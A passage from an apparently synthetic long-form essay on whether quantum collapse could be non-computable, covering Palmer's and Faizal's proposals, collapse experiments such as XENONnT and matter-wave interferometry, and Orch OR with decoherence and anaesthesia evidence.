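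This comes closer than the other suggestions to a rule for individual outcomes, because the law and the exact starting state fix the result. However, if the law and the starting state are computable, a computer can follow the law for any finite time, and real detectors give their readings after a finite time. Only the eventual outcome may be non-computable, and by Myrvold's distinction between a state at a given time and a question about all time, that is the routine kind of non-computability.

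Palmer later extended the idea to the whole universe. He took as his model three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified description of convection. Almost any solution soon approaches a butterfly-shaped fractal with infinitely fine layers. This fractal is an invariant set, which means that a state exactly on it has always been on it and always will be. In *The Invariant Set Postulate* (2008), Palmer proposed that the universe is a deterministic system with a fractal invariant set, and that only states on this set are physically possible.

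In Palmer's theory, if an experimenter measures an electron's spin vertically, the universe in which they measured it horizontally may lie off the invariant set. The question of what the horizontal measurement would have shown then has no answer, though people usually assume it does. This lets Palmer avoid arguments such as Bell's, which compare the results of measurements that nobody can make together. He adds that the set is non-computable, so no algorithm can decide which of these alternatives are possible.

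But the set is non-computable only in a weak sense. Palmer relies on results by the mathematician Lenore Blum and her colleagues about whether machines that handle real numbers exactly can decide if a given point belongs to a given set. Deciding this is hard even for simple sets. A machine that reads a number one digit at a time can never confirm that the number is exactly 0, because after a million zeros the next digit might be a 1. Yet it can easily draw the set {0}. Similarly, Daniel Graça, Cristóbal Rojas and Ning Zhong proved in 2018 that a Turing machine can calculate the shape of a standard geometric version of Lorenz's butterfly to any accuracy. Lorenz's equations are also computable.

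The latest form of the theory, set out in Palmer's *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (2025), replaces the continuous range of quantum states with a discrete one. A state is defined only for measurements in which the probability of each result is a whole number divided by L, a large whole number that depends on the system's mass and energy. A similar rule applies to the complex part of the coefficients. Palmer attributes the discreteness to gravity.

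With the unrealistically small value L = 25, our electron's state 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩ is a string of 25 symbols for a vertical measurement, 9 for "up" and 16 for "down", which gives the Born rule's probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. For an exactly horizontal measurement, the probability of "right" is 0.98, which would need 24.5 of the 25 symbols, so the state is undefined for that measurement.

The order of the symbols depends on a rearrangement, ξ, that represents the electron's relation to the rest of the universe. It acts as a hidden variable that accounts for the apparent randomness of the result, but Palmer says only that ξ is specific and unknown, and gives no way to work it out. The non-computability has largely gone too, because any finite string is computable. Palmer mentions non-computable numbers as something that ordinary quantum mechanics allows in its states. The Schrödinger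 equation holds unmodified, even during measurement. Palmer represents measurement as a repeated shift of digits, much like the doubling rule, and takes its duration from Penrose's and Diósi's formula for τ.

Palmer's proposal, unlike the others, makes a prediction that experiments could soon contradict. According to Palmer, N entangled two-state systems hold only N × L bits, while ordinary quantum theory needs 2^(N+1) − 2 numbers to describe them. With L = 25, there would be at least one bit per number up to N = 6, but not at N = 7. Palmer estimates that the limit for the components of present quantum computers is between about 200 and 400, and that it will never exceed 1,000. Past the limit, quantum algorithms that need all their components fully entangled should stop gaining speed. A machine that kept gaining speed past the limit would refute the theory, but one that stopped would not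 show that anything in nature is non-computable.

### Collapse as the action of a truth predicate

The most sweeping recent claim is in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), by the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino. The paper treats a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with finitely many axioms and mechanical rules of proof. If the system is consistent and contains arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that some true sentences in its language have no proof within it. The paper also uses the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a system cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, its language would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not.

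They therefore add an external truth predicate, T, which marks sentences as true without deriving them by an algorithm. They hold that T is part of nature. They also hold that quantum logic is undecidable, so a proper mechanism of collapse must lie outside the algorithmic part of quantum mechanics, and they say gravitational collapse of the wave function can be interpreted as T acting on quantum states. They conclude that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. Faizal, Shabir and Khan (2024), in *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything*, had already argued from Tarski's theorem and Penrose's Gödelian argument that a non-algorithmic understanding must operate in a "Platonic realm" outside space and time.

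The argument of Faizal and colleagues does not establish that any physical process is non-computable. Redden's *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) explains why with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. Each step is easy to compute. Yet people can build a universal computer out of Life patterns, so no algorithm can decide for every pattern whether it will ever settle down, and any consistent formal theory of the game that contains arithmetic leaves some truths about it unproved. The argument would therefore seem to show that nobody can simulate the Game of Life, although any laptop can run it.

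The mathematician Timothy Chow had made a similar point to an earlier enquirer. Chow (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, described a bomb controlled by a computer that sets it off if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. He asked whether physicists should worry that their theories could not predict whether the bomb would explode. The Lean-checked proof that Levent Alpöge made with Claude, described earlier, means that it never will. Before that proof, nobody could be certain of this, but the computer would have carried out each step of its search by ordinary physics.

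The GRW model is a more direct counterexample to the claim about collapse, because it describes a collapse mechanism that a program can simulate using random numbers. The undecidability of quantum logic does not prevent this. It concerns general questions about which statements hold in every quantum system, and simulating collapse does not require answering them.

T also does not select outcomes. One of the conditions on T is that any sentence it marks as true must hold in every model of the original theory, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. If the theory allows an electron to go either up or down, "this electron goes up" fails in some models, so T cannot mark it as true. The condition also excludes the unprovable truths that T is supposed to supply, because Gödel proved in 1929 that, in systems of the type described, any sentence that holds in every model has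 a proof. The condition could be weakened to require only that the sentence be true in the actual world, but T would then mark "this electron goes up" as true exactly when the electron goes up, which does not explain why it does.

Published reactions have been divided. In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026), a co-author of the 2024 paper, praised the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino paper as brave and original, but asked it to state clearly that the non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature and not to human minds. Smith and Stocks (2026) consider the appeal to such understanding "closer to theology or poetry" than to physics.

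Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) accept the clarification in their reply to Khan. They argue that human reasoning might be inconsistent but reality cannot be, so the usual objection to Penrose does not apply to their argument. They leave out the possibility that reality is consistent and computable while every theory of it leaves some long-run questions undecided, as in the Game of Life. They also say that the measurement problem remains open and that their framework is "orthogonal" to the debates about it, which makes it hard to see what remains of their reading of collapse.

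### Aaronson's comparison

Aaronson shares Penrose's interest in connecting the mind to physics and to the special state in which the universe began, but he accepts almost none of the rest of Penrose's account. He suggests that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that even probabilities can't describe our uncertainty about them. If brains amplify freebits into decisions, nobody could fully predict a person's choices, even statistically.

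He lists seven differences between his view and Penrose's. He does not try to explain consciousness, does not credit mathematicians with a special perception of truth, and does not use Gödel's theorem. He sees no barrier to a computer that converses like a human, and he needs no unusual biology. He also proposes neither a collapse process nor non-computable laws.

Aaronson thinks Penrose's Gödelian argument proves something much weaker than Penrose wants. Anyone who has an AI system's code can show, without using a Gödel sentence, that the system is an automaton, by checking that its answers match those predicted from the code. Aaronson thinks the important question is whether other physical beings could know the program that a mind follows, not whether it follows one.

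He doubts objective reduction because he finds the existing models ugly and contrived, GRW more so than Penrose's. He also cites the AdS/CFT correspondence, a mathematical link between gravity in one kind of curved space and an ordinary quantum theory on its boundary, as evidence that quantum mechanics can be combined with gravity without being changed. That evidence is indirect, since the best-understood cases are universes curved differently from ours.

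His criticism of non-computable physics is stronger. He observes that Penrose seems to treat the location of the non-computability as a weak point, and that the best evidence Penrose offers is Markov's theorem and Geroch and Hartle's speculation. The later proposals have not fixed this, and nobody has published a physically motivated law that takes the state of an electron and its surroundings and yields a definite, non-computable choice between "up" and "down".

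Aaronson also argues from the history of physics. The known laws seem to prevent any device from quickly solving some problems that a computer can solve given enough time, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. The halting problem is vastly harder. Centuries of research have produced many laws, and a computer can simulate all of them from given starting conditions. Someone who accepts Penrose's argument can reply that mathematicians' brains are the exception, but then the case for non-computable physics again rests entirely on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

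Nothing in established physics suggests that a short program could generate the universe's initial state. Aaronson's freebits require that no simple and complete description of that state exists. Such complexity would help a mathematician only if it happened to encode the answers to mathematical questions, and Aaronson sees no evidence that it does.

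## Laboratory tests of gravitational collapse

Penrose's formula predicts how long a superposition lasts, though not which outcome follows, and physicists have tried to test that lifetime in two ways. Indirect tests look for side effects of random collapses in ordinary matter, which doesn't require preparing a superposition. Direct tests put a body in two places at once and check whether the superposition ends after the predicted time. Only the indirect tests have produced results relevant to gravitational collapse.

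### Radiation from a germanium crystal

The random shaking in Diósi's model should warm matter as well as make it radiate. The strength of both effects depends on R₀, the width over which the model spreads the mass of each nucleus. A smaller R₀ makes the mass more concentrated and the shaking stronger. Donadi and colleagues calculated that if R₀ were 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton, a gas would warm by roughly a ten-thousandth of a degree every second, or nearly nine degrees a day, which does not happen in real gases.

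Radiation is a more sensitive test. The number of photons that a piece of matter should emit per second, per unit of frequency, is

dΓ/dω = 2Ge²N²Nₐ / (3π^(3/2) ε₀c³R₀³ω)

Here Nₐ is the number of atoms, N the number of protons in each, e the charge of a proton, ω the photon's frequency, c the speed of light and ε₀ the electric constant. The factor N² appears because the experiment looked for photons with wavelengths much longer than a nucleus. At these wavelengths, the 32 protons of a germanium nucleus radiate like a single charge and emit 1,024 times as much radiation as one proton. The electrons are too far from the nucleus to cancel this radiation.

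The team used a germanium crystal, 8 centimetres in both width and length, as both emitter and detector. Around it they placed 62 kilograms of very pure copper, which should also radiate, and a thick lead shield. The apparatus was in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the mountain above reduces cosmic rays by a factor of nearly a million. Over about 62 days of running in 2014 and 2015, the detector recorded 576 events with energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. A simulation of the known radioactivity in the materials predicted 506.

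For this apparatus the model predicts 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³ / R₀³ events. With Penrose's value for R₀, the nuclear spread of about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, that is about 144,000 events. Even if collapse caused all 70 unexplained events, the prediction would be about 2,000 times too high, a gap too large for any plausible error in the simulation to explain. The team concluded, with 95 per cent probability, that R₀ must be larger than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres.

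Later searches have raised the lower limit on R₀. The Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, reached about 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres in 2022, after an error is corrected and the result is converted to the same convention. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest limit, from a dark-matter detector at Gran Sasso that contains 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. The team searched for X-rays of much lower energy, with wavelengths comparable to the size of an atom. At those wavelengths, radiation from the electrons partly cancels radiation from the nucleus, and this was the first search to allow for that effect. The team found no excess and concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that R₀ exceeds 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, some 90 times the nuclear spread in germanium.

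R₀ has an upper limit, because if mass were smeared too widely, visible objects could stay in two places at once. Aprile and colleagues cite a calculation that R₀ must be below about 10⁻⁷ metres for objects about 10 micrometres across to collapse within a hundredth of a second, roughly the time resolution of the human eye. The values of R₀ still allowed in Diósi's model therefore span a factor of about 200.

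The same data also count against the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber. If the noise that causes the collapses is equally strong at all frequencies, the values they originally proposed for the two constants, used in the later, continuous version of the theory, disagree with the xenon data by nine standard deviations. These searches have constrained only collapse laws that a computer can simulate, because no others are precise enough to predict any radiation. The results don't favour a non-computable law, since a physicist can change the noise and still have a law that a computer can simulate.

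### Penrose's reply, and what could refute him

In 2021 Donadi and colleagues wrote that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out". In 2026 Curceanu and colleagues, who include three of the same physicists, wrote that his lifetime formula by itself "was not tested at all". The 2021 paper had assumed that collapse, like radioactive decay, happens at random moments at a constant average rate. Combined with the lifetime τ, this assumption leads to Diósi's equation, which predicts radiation. The assumption was reasonable because Penrose himself compares a superposition to an unstable nucleus, and Donadi and colleagues point out that a 2019 paper he co-authored explicitly uses random decay.

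Defenders of Diósi's approach can also suppose that the fluctuations are slow. A photon of a million electronvolts oscillates about 2.4 × 10²⁰ times a second, and a field without such fast fluctuations would produce few such photons. Curceanu and colleagues accept this possibility but insist that its supporters specify the noise and test it against experiments at lower frequencies.

Penrose accepts that the Gran Sasso experiment appears to have disproved the heating, which he attributes to the jumps in Diósi's model. His own picture has a smooth classical reality without these jumps. He adds that heating would make planets gradually heavier, which seems unlikely given how precisely astronomers track them. This second argument is weak because, with R₀ equal to the nuclear spread, the formula of Donadi and colleagues implies that a planet's mass would grow by less than one part in 10²⁰ a year.

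The main reply is consistent with the data, but it means that radiation searches can no longer count against Penrose's proposal, however sensitive they become. The lifetime τ is then the only prediction left that experiments could refute. Penrose holds that both alternatives persist until the collapse, so interference between them should still disappear after about τ. A superposition that kept its full interference for many times τ would contradict him. It would have to last that long because the two conventions for E_G differ by a factor of about 25.

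### The mirror and the condensate

William Marshall, Christoph Simon, Penrose and Dirk Bouwmeester proposed the first detailed direct test in 2003. A single photon meets a half-silvered mirror and enters a superposition of two paths. On one path it bounces many times against a tiny mirror on a flexible support, pushing it slightly, and on the other it never touches the tiny mirror. This puts the tiny mirror in a superposition of moved and unmoved. The tiny mirror swings back after one oscillation, and the photon's two paths can then interfere again only if the superposition has not collapsed.

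Donadi and colleagues estimate that a superposition of a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms would last 0.002 to 0.013 seconds, using the convention with the larger E_G. The convention used here for the droplet gives about 0.05 to 0.3 seconds. Nobody has carried out the experiment. Curceanu and colleagues explain that the mirror needs extreme isolation from its surroundings, above all from thermal noise, which would otherwise destroy the interference before gravitational collapse could.

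Another weakness of the design is that the predicted lifetime depends heavily on how precisely each nucleus is assumed to be located. The photon would move the mirror by far less than the width of an atom, so almost all of E_G would come from the slight shift of each nucleus from its former position. If the interference had survived, Penrose's defenders could have argued that the nuclei were more spread out than expected. A body that moves by more than its own width avoids this problem because its E_G depends almost entirely on its total mass and size.

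In 2019 Richard Howl, Penrose and Ivette Fuentes proposed using a Bose–Einstein condensate instead, a gas so cold that its atoms share a single quantum state. Each atom is spread over the whole cloud, so the mass distribution is smooth and the question about nuclei does not arise. But the gas has very little mass for its size. At a typical density of 10¹⁴ atoms per cubic centimetre, a superposition lifetime of one second requires about 140 billion caesium atoms in a cloud 1.4 millimetres wide, and the cloud's two positions must be farther apart than that.

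The experiment also needs a superposition of all the atoms on the left and all of them on the right. Simply splitting a condensate puts each atom in both places independently, so two typical alternatives differ by only a few hundred thousand of the 140 billion atoms. Because E_G depends on the square of the mass difference, a superposition made this way would last billions of times longer. Nobody has made the all-or-nothing kind with anything like the required number of atoms.

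### The heaviest superposition so far

A group in Vienna holds the record for the most massive particle in an interference experiment, according to the University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity*. In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) describe sending sodium clusters, each about 8 nanometres wide and containing 5,000 to 10,000 atoms, through three gratings made of ultraviolet light. The first grating removes every cluster except those close to its dark lines, which are 133 nanometres apart. Confining a cluster so tightly makes its wave function spread out until it covers several lines of the second grating. Beyond that grating, the parts of the wave function overlap and form stripes, which the experimenters detect by sliding the third grating sideways in small steps.

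The group varied the laser power of the second grating to test for interference, because ordinary particles that pass through three gratings also cast a striped shadow. The contrast of the stripes changed as quantum theory predicts, and clearly differently from the shadows of classical particles. For clusters of 400,000 to a million atomic mass units, the stripes were even sharper, but quantum and classical theory predict the same contrast there, so those clusters don't count towards the record.

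The clusters behind the record have an average mass of 172,000 atomic mass units, or 2.9 × 10⁻²² kilograms. BBC Science Focus' *The world's biggest Schrödinger's cat just pushed quantum physics to the limit* gives the separation as 133 nanometres, more than ten times the width of a cluster. For a sodium ball of this size and separation,

E_G ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ joules and τ ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds

which is about 2,100 years. With the larger E_G it is about 80 years. A cluster crosses the apparatus in 12 milliseconds, so Penrose's collapse would almost never happen on the way. The experiment is a severe test of some other changes to the Schrödinger equation, but it cannot touch his.

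Other experiments have achieved a larger mass or a larger separation, but not both. Pedalino and colleagues mention single atoms in two places half a metre apart, and a vibrating crystal, with an effective mass of 16 micrograms, in a superposition of motions that differ by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. The atoms are far too light to test Penrose's proposal. The crystal is heavy enough, but its displacement is a tiny fraction of the width of a nucleus, and by Penrose's formula the superposition would last at least thousands of years.

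The Vienna group thinks a vertical version of its apparatus could increase both the mass and the flight time a hundredfold. The superposition's lifetime would then fall to about a year, but the flight would last only about a second.

Heavier particles are harder to use. They need light of shorter wavelength, and according to *Localized Decoherence as a Constructive Tool* (2026), a single scattered photon can eventually reveal where the particle is and destroy the superposition. It is also hard to separate the two alternatives in the superposition. According to *Proposal for matter-wave interferometry with a rare-earth-doped microparticle* (2026), after a particle of mass m absorbs a photon, they move apart by ħkT/m in a time T, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. For a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and orange light, this is about a millionth of a micrometre in a second. Experimenters would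 have to repeat the push a great many times or use another force.

### Diamonds that gravity might entangle

A group led by Sougato Bose and Anupam Mazumdar wants to use magnets to test the quantum nature of gravity. Their 2025 programme paper, *A spin-based pathway to testing the quantum nature of gravity*, has Penrose and Fuentes among its authors. Penrose reports that the paper includes an experiment on the equivalence principle. In quantum theory this principle implies a phase that grows with the cube of the time, and the experiment found this phase. The result supports one of the ideas behind Penrose's argument, but only for a quantum system in the Earth's fixed gravitational field. It does not show what happens when the source of the gravity is itself in two places at once.

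The main plan uses two tiny diamonds, each containing a spin. An uneven magnetic field pushes a diamond one way if its spin is up and the other way if it is down, so a superposition of spins becomes a superposition of places. With both diamonds in two places, there are four combinations of positions. Gravity shifts the phase of each combination by an amount that depends on the distance between the diamonds, which should entangle the spins. A classical interaction acting locally on each diamond could not entangle them, so entanglement would be evidence that gravity is quantum.

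In *1-10 Hz matter-wave interferometer to test the spin entanglement witness*, Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) plan for target masses of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, separations of 1 to 20 micrometres and holding times of 0.1 to 1 second. Penrose expects collapse under these conditions. The table gives lifetimes for smooth solid balls, using the smaller E_G.

| Body | Mass (kg) | Separation | Time in superposition | Lifetime τ |
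|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium cluster, achieved | 2.9 × 10⁻²² | 133 nanometres | 0.012 seconds | 2,100 years |
| Cluster a hundred times heavier, hoped for | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 133 nanometres | about 1 second | about 1 year |
| Lighter diamond, planned | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 micrometres | 0.1 to 1 second | 0.56 seconds |
| Heavier diamond, planned | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10 micrometres | 0.1 to 1 second | 0.013 seconds |

The heavier diamond has about 35 million times the mass of the sodium cluster, and the experimenters would have to hold it in superposition up to 80 times longer, over a separation 75 times greater. Vibration is one of the main obstacles. An unwanted acceleration of 10⁻¹⁵ metres per second squared, lasting one second, would shift the phase between the diamond's two positions by about a radian and blur the interference. Bose and colleagues compare the low noise level they need with that of the next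 generation of gravitational-wave detectors.

If Penrose is right, the experiment should find no entanglement. For two of the heavier diamonds 40 micrometres apart, gravity shifts the phases by at most 1.6 radians a second, so entanglement takes most of a second to build up, but by his estimate each superposition should last about an eightieth of a second. Finding entanglement would refute that estimate and suggest that gravity follows the quantum rules he expects it to break. Failing to find it would be much weaker evidence, because any disturbance from the surroundings would also prevent entanglement.

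### What a collapse would show

If a diamond kept its interference for 50 or 100 lifetimes, Penrose would have no account of when collapse happens and little reason to connect it with gravity. His argument from Gödel's theorem would be unaffected, but he would have to look elsewhere in physics for the non-computable process.

If the interference disappears, the first possible cause to consider is decoherence. Experimenters can distinguish it from Penrose's collapse by changing the conditions. Decoherence from air depends on the pressure, and decoherence from heat radiation depends on the temperature, but Penrose's rate depends only on how the mass is arranged. His rate is 32 times higher for a solid ball of twice the radius and the same density, and it hardly changes with separation once the two superposed positions are several widths apart. If a loss of interference remained in the best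 vacuum and at the lowest temperature, and followed this pattern for bodies of several sizes and shapes, it would be strong evidence for objective reduction. It would also contradict many worlds and the usual form of Bohm's theory. A search for heating in the same bodies could then help to decide between Diósi's random jumps and Penrose's smooth histories.

Such a discovery would show that quantum theory is incomplete and that collapse is a real event. It would not test whether collapse is non-computable, because a purely random collapse law predicts the same loss of interference at the same time.

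Experimenters would have to study which way each collapse goes to learn anything about non-computability. No finite list of results could settle whether collapse is computable. But if bodies in the state 0.6 |left⟩ + 0.8 |right⟩ ended up on the left 40 per cent of the time, instead of the 36 per cent the Born rule predicts, or if their results followed a pattern, the textbook version of R would be wrong. A program could describe any pattern that physicists found in the data, however, so such a pattern would point towards a computable law.

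A better test would need a theory that connects collapse with mathematics, as the rule of Penrose's tile universe does. Physicists might then arrange masses to represent a program, and the theory might predict a collapse to the left if the program halts and to the right if it doesn't. They could check the answer only for programs whose behaviour somebody had settled by running them or by proof. A long series of correct answers, including some that mathematicians confirmed only later, would be astonishing, but a very fast computable process could produce the same series.

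The evidence would therefore have to be of the indirect kind Penrose described in 1996, in this case a well-tested law for collapse outcomes whose mathematics is not computable in general. A law that fixed each outcome in advance might also provide evidence of non-computability, through the theorem of Bendersky and colleagues on faster-than-light signals. Both approaches require a law for individual collapses, which Penrose does not have, so for now experimenters can test the predicted lifetime of a superposition but not whether collapse is computable.

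## Whether brains could make use of collapse

A non-computable collapse would explain mathematical understanding only if brains could use it. A superposition in the brain would have to last until gravity ended it, and the result would have to affect what neurons do. When Penrose published *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989, he knew of no part of a neuron that might meet these conditions. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, had been studying cell structures called microtubules, and in the 1990s he and Penrose developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

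### Collapse in microtubules

Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. Their walls are made of the protein tubulin, and a neuron contains roughly a billion tubulin molecules. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) describe the theory in *Consciousness in the universe* as involving a repeating cycle.

1. Signals from other neurons set the states of the tubulins. Each tubulin has two basic states, which differ in the direction of an electric or magnetic dipole.

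2. The tubulins enter superpositions of both states, become entangled with one another, and evolve under U, like the parts of a quantum computer.

3. If nothing disturbs them for a time τ ≈ ħ/E_G, they collapse and each tubulin ends up in one state. Hameroff and Penrose identify this event with a moment of consciousness.

4. The selected states influence whether the neuron fires and how its connections change.

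They suggest that the cycle might repeat about 40 times a second, because they regard rhythms of 30 to 90 cycles a second as the best electrical sign of consciousness. They also cite recordings from awake animals, in which the voltage that triggers a cortical neuron varies from one firing to the next. That variation could come from an influence inside the cell, though not necessarily a quantum one.

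Hameroff and Penrose accept that everything before the collapse is computable. They suggest that the collapse selects states "in accordance with some non-computational new physics", but they do not explain why this selection should lead a mathematician towards the truth.

### How much protein must take part

A lifetime of 25 milliseconds, one cycle of a 40-per-second rhythm, requires an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Hameroff and Penrose assume that when a tubulin changes state, each of its atomic nuclei moves by about its own width, a few millionths of a nanometre. For a carbon nucleus of mass m and radius a, this contributes about Gm²/a, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. They calculate that reaching the required E_G takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. A lifetime of 500 milliseconds requires a twentieth of the energy and, because the contributions of the nuclei add up, a twentieth as many tubulins, about 10⁹.

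Twenty neurons contain 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. If only one tubulin in a thousand takes part, that many participating tubulins would require 20,000 neurons, which agrees with estimates that conscious events involve 10,000 to 100,000 neurons. The agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has measured the fraction, and one tubulin in a hundred would give 2,000 neurons.

The protein involved would weigh about 4 billionths of a gram, as much as a water droplet 20 micrometres wide. That is over 300 times the mass of the heavier diamond in the planned gravity experiments, and more than ten billion times the mass of the sodium clusters that hold the interference record.

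The estimate also treats each nucleus as sharply located, although in a cold germanium crystal the spread of each nucleus is about a thousand times the shift assumed here. If the nuclei in tubulin are as spread out, the two alternatives overlap almost completely and E_G falls by a factor of tens of billions. A collapse within 25 milliseconds would then need about 10²¹ tubulins, but the whole brain has only about 10²⁰. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that the spread is very uncertain, but base their figures on sharply located nuclei.

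In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose added a version with a much shorter lifetime. In this version, microtubules vibrate in a superposition of two frequencies, 10.000000 and 10.000040 million cycles a second. The difference produces a slow beat of 40 cycles a second, as two slightly mistuned violin strings do. Collapse would then fix the timing of the beat, and the superposition might need to last only 10⁻⁸ seconds. But a shorter lifetime requires a larger E_G. They put the requirement at about 10¹⁸ tubulins in a billion neurons, or one per cent of the brain, although scaling their earlier figure in proportion gives about 5 × 10¹⁶.

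### Disturbance from ions and water

Warm, salty water surrounds the microtubules, and its molecules and ions can destroy a superposition long before gravity does. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) estimated that a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing for about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Such a neuron has about a million sodium ions in a superposition of being inside and outside its membrane, and a single collision is enough to reveal where an ion is.

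For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling disturbance that carries an electric charge, in a superposition of two places. A nearby ion feels a slightly different force in each case, so its motion soon reveals where the kink is. The superposition lasts for a time of roughly

t = 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m the ion's mass, T the temperature, k Boltzmann's constant, N the number of unit charges q in the kink, and s the distance between the kink's two positions. With about 1,000 charges and a separation of 24 nanometres, t is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system. He added that any quantum process that communicates with neurons would lose its coherence through them, however well protected it was otherwise.

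Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Orch OR does not involve kinks in two places. The two states of a tubulin differ only by a tiny shift of its nuclei, so the separation s should be about ten million times smaller. They also replaced the kink's charge with the dipole of a tubulin, since the charges around a microtubule largely cancel, and accounted for how water and protein weaken electrical forces. These changes lengthened the estimated decoherence time to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also proposed that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin might keep free ions hundreds of nanometres away, which would raise the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds, long enough for Orch OR.

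They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter-lived superpositions at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters find. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a general law, but it matters less at body temperature, because Tegmark derived the formula for ions that move freely, and ions in very cold matter do not.

The correction to s is justified, but the reply's calculation uses the dipole of one tubulin, whereas Orch OR needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a single joint superposition. The ions near each of these tubulins help to reveal which alternative is present. If they act independently, the superposition's lifetime is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins, here about 140,000. Even the most optimistic figure, 10⁻¹ seconds, then becomes less than a millionth of a second, about 35,000 times too short. For the beat version with 10¹⁸ tubulins, the same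 reasoning gives 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, which is 100 times too short.

Published estimates of decoherence times still differ enormously. *Quantum Models of Mind* lists 10⁻⁹ seconds for one model of a microtubule's surroundings and 10⁻¹⁶ for another. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agrees with Tegmark, while the philosophers Xun Ma and Aoping Wang, in *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026), consider 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds reasonable. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) questions Tegmark's assumption that the surroundings keep no memory of earlier disturbances. In ordinary water the memory lasts at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, so his conclusion about neurons stands. Around microtubules it might last much longer, in which case his figure would not be an upper limit. The paper does not establish that microtubules have any useful coherence.

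Quantum computing in microtubules would not by itself support Penrose's proposal that gravity causes collapse. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) argues that microtubules could act as quantum computers at body temperature, but it predicts that their ordinary surroundings, not gravity, would end their superpositions.

### Microtubule drugs and anaesthesia

Anaesthetics such as isoflurane bind to tubulin, among many other proteins. If they cause unconsciousness by binding to tubulin, a drug that stabilizes microtubules might interfere with them. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They repeatedly anaesthetized eight male rats with 4 per cent isoflurane, before and after an injection of epothilone B, and timed how long each rat took to stop righting itself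 when turned on its back. The researchers timing the rats did not know which drug each had received. Seven of the eight rats took longer after the injection, and the average increase across all eight was 69 seconds (p = 0.0016).

The main weakness is that every session with epothilone came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have been developing a tolerance to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received epothilone had also slowed, by 69 seconds, by the end of a long series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance explains at most 40 seconds of the effect in the main group. Leaving out eight extreme sessions also lowers the likely range of the effect from 37–109 seconds to 13–43. The drug probably has some effect, but a group given dummy injections on the same schedule would have provided a much better measure of its size.

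Ma and Wang report that a later study with other microtubule drugs broadly replicated the rat study's result in mice. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat study, calls the confirmation dramatic in *Conscious active inference II*. Evidence from people is mixed. Breast-cancer patients who had taken taxanes, another group of microtubule-stabilizing drugs, needed more opioid painkillers during surgery, and their blood pressure rose more at the first incision, but they did not need more anaesthetic.

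These experiments bear on whether microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. They do not test for quantum effects, because a drug that binds to microtubules can affect a neuron through ordinary chemistry, such as by changing how the neuron transports materials to its synapses. Resistance to anaesthetics also has many possible causes. According to *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals*, isoflurane works mainly by strengthening GABA-A receptors, which quieten neurons. *Parafacial GABAergic neurone ablation induces behavioural resistance to volatile anaesthetic-induced hypnosis* reports that mice became resistant after researchers destroyed a particular group of neurons, and that experiment did include a randomized control group. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reports that defects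 in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, also alter sensitivity.

### Light and other quantum effects

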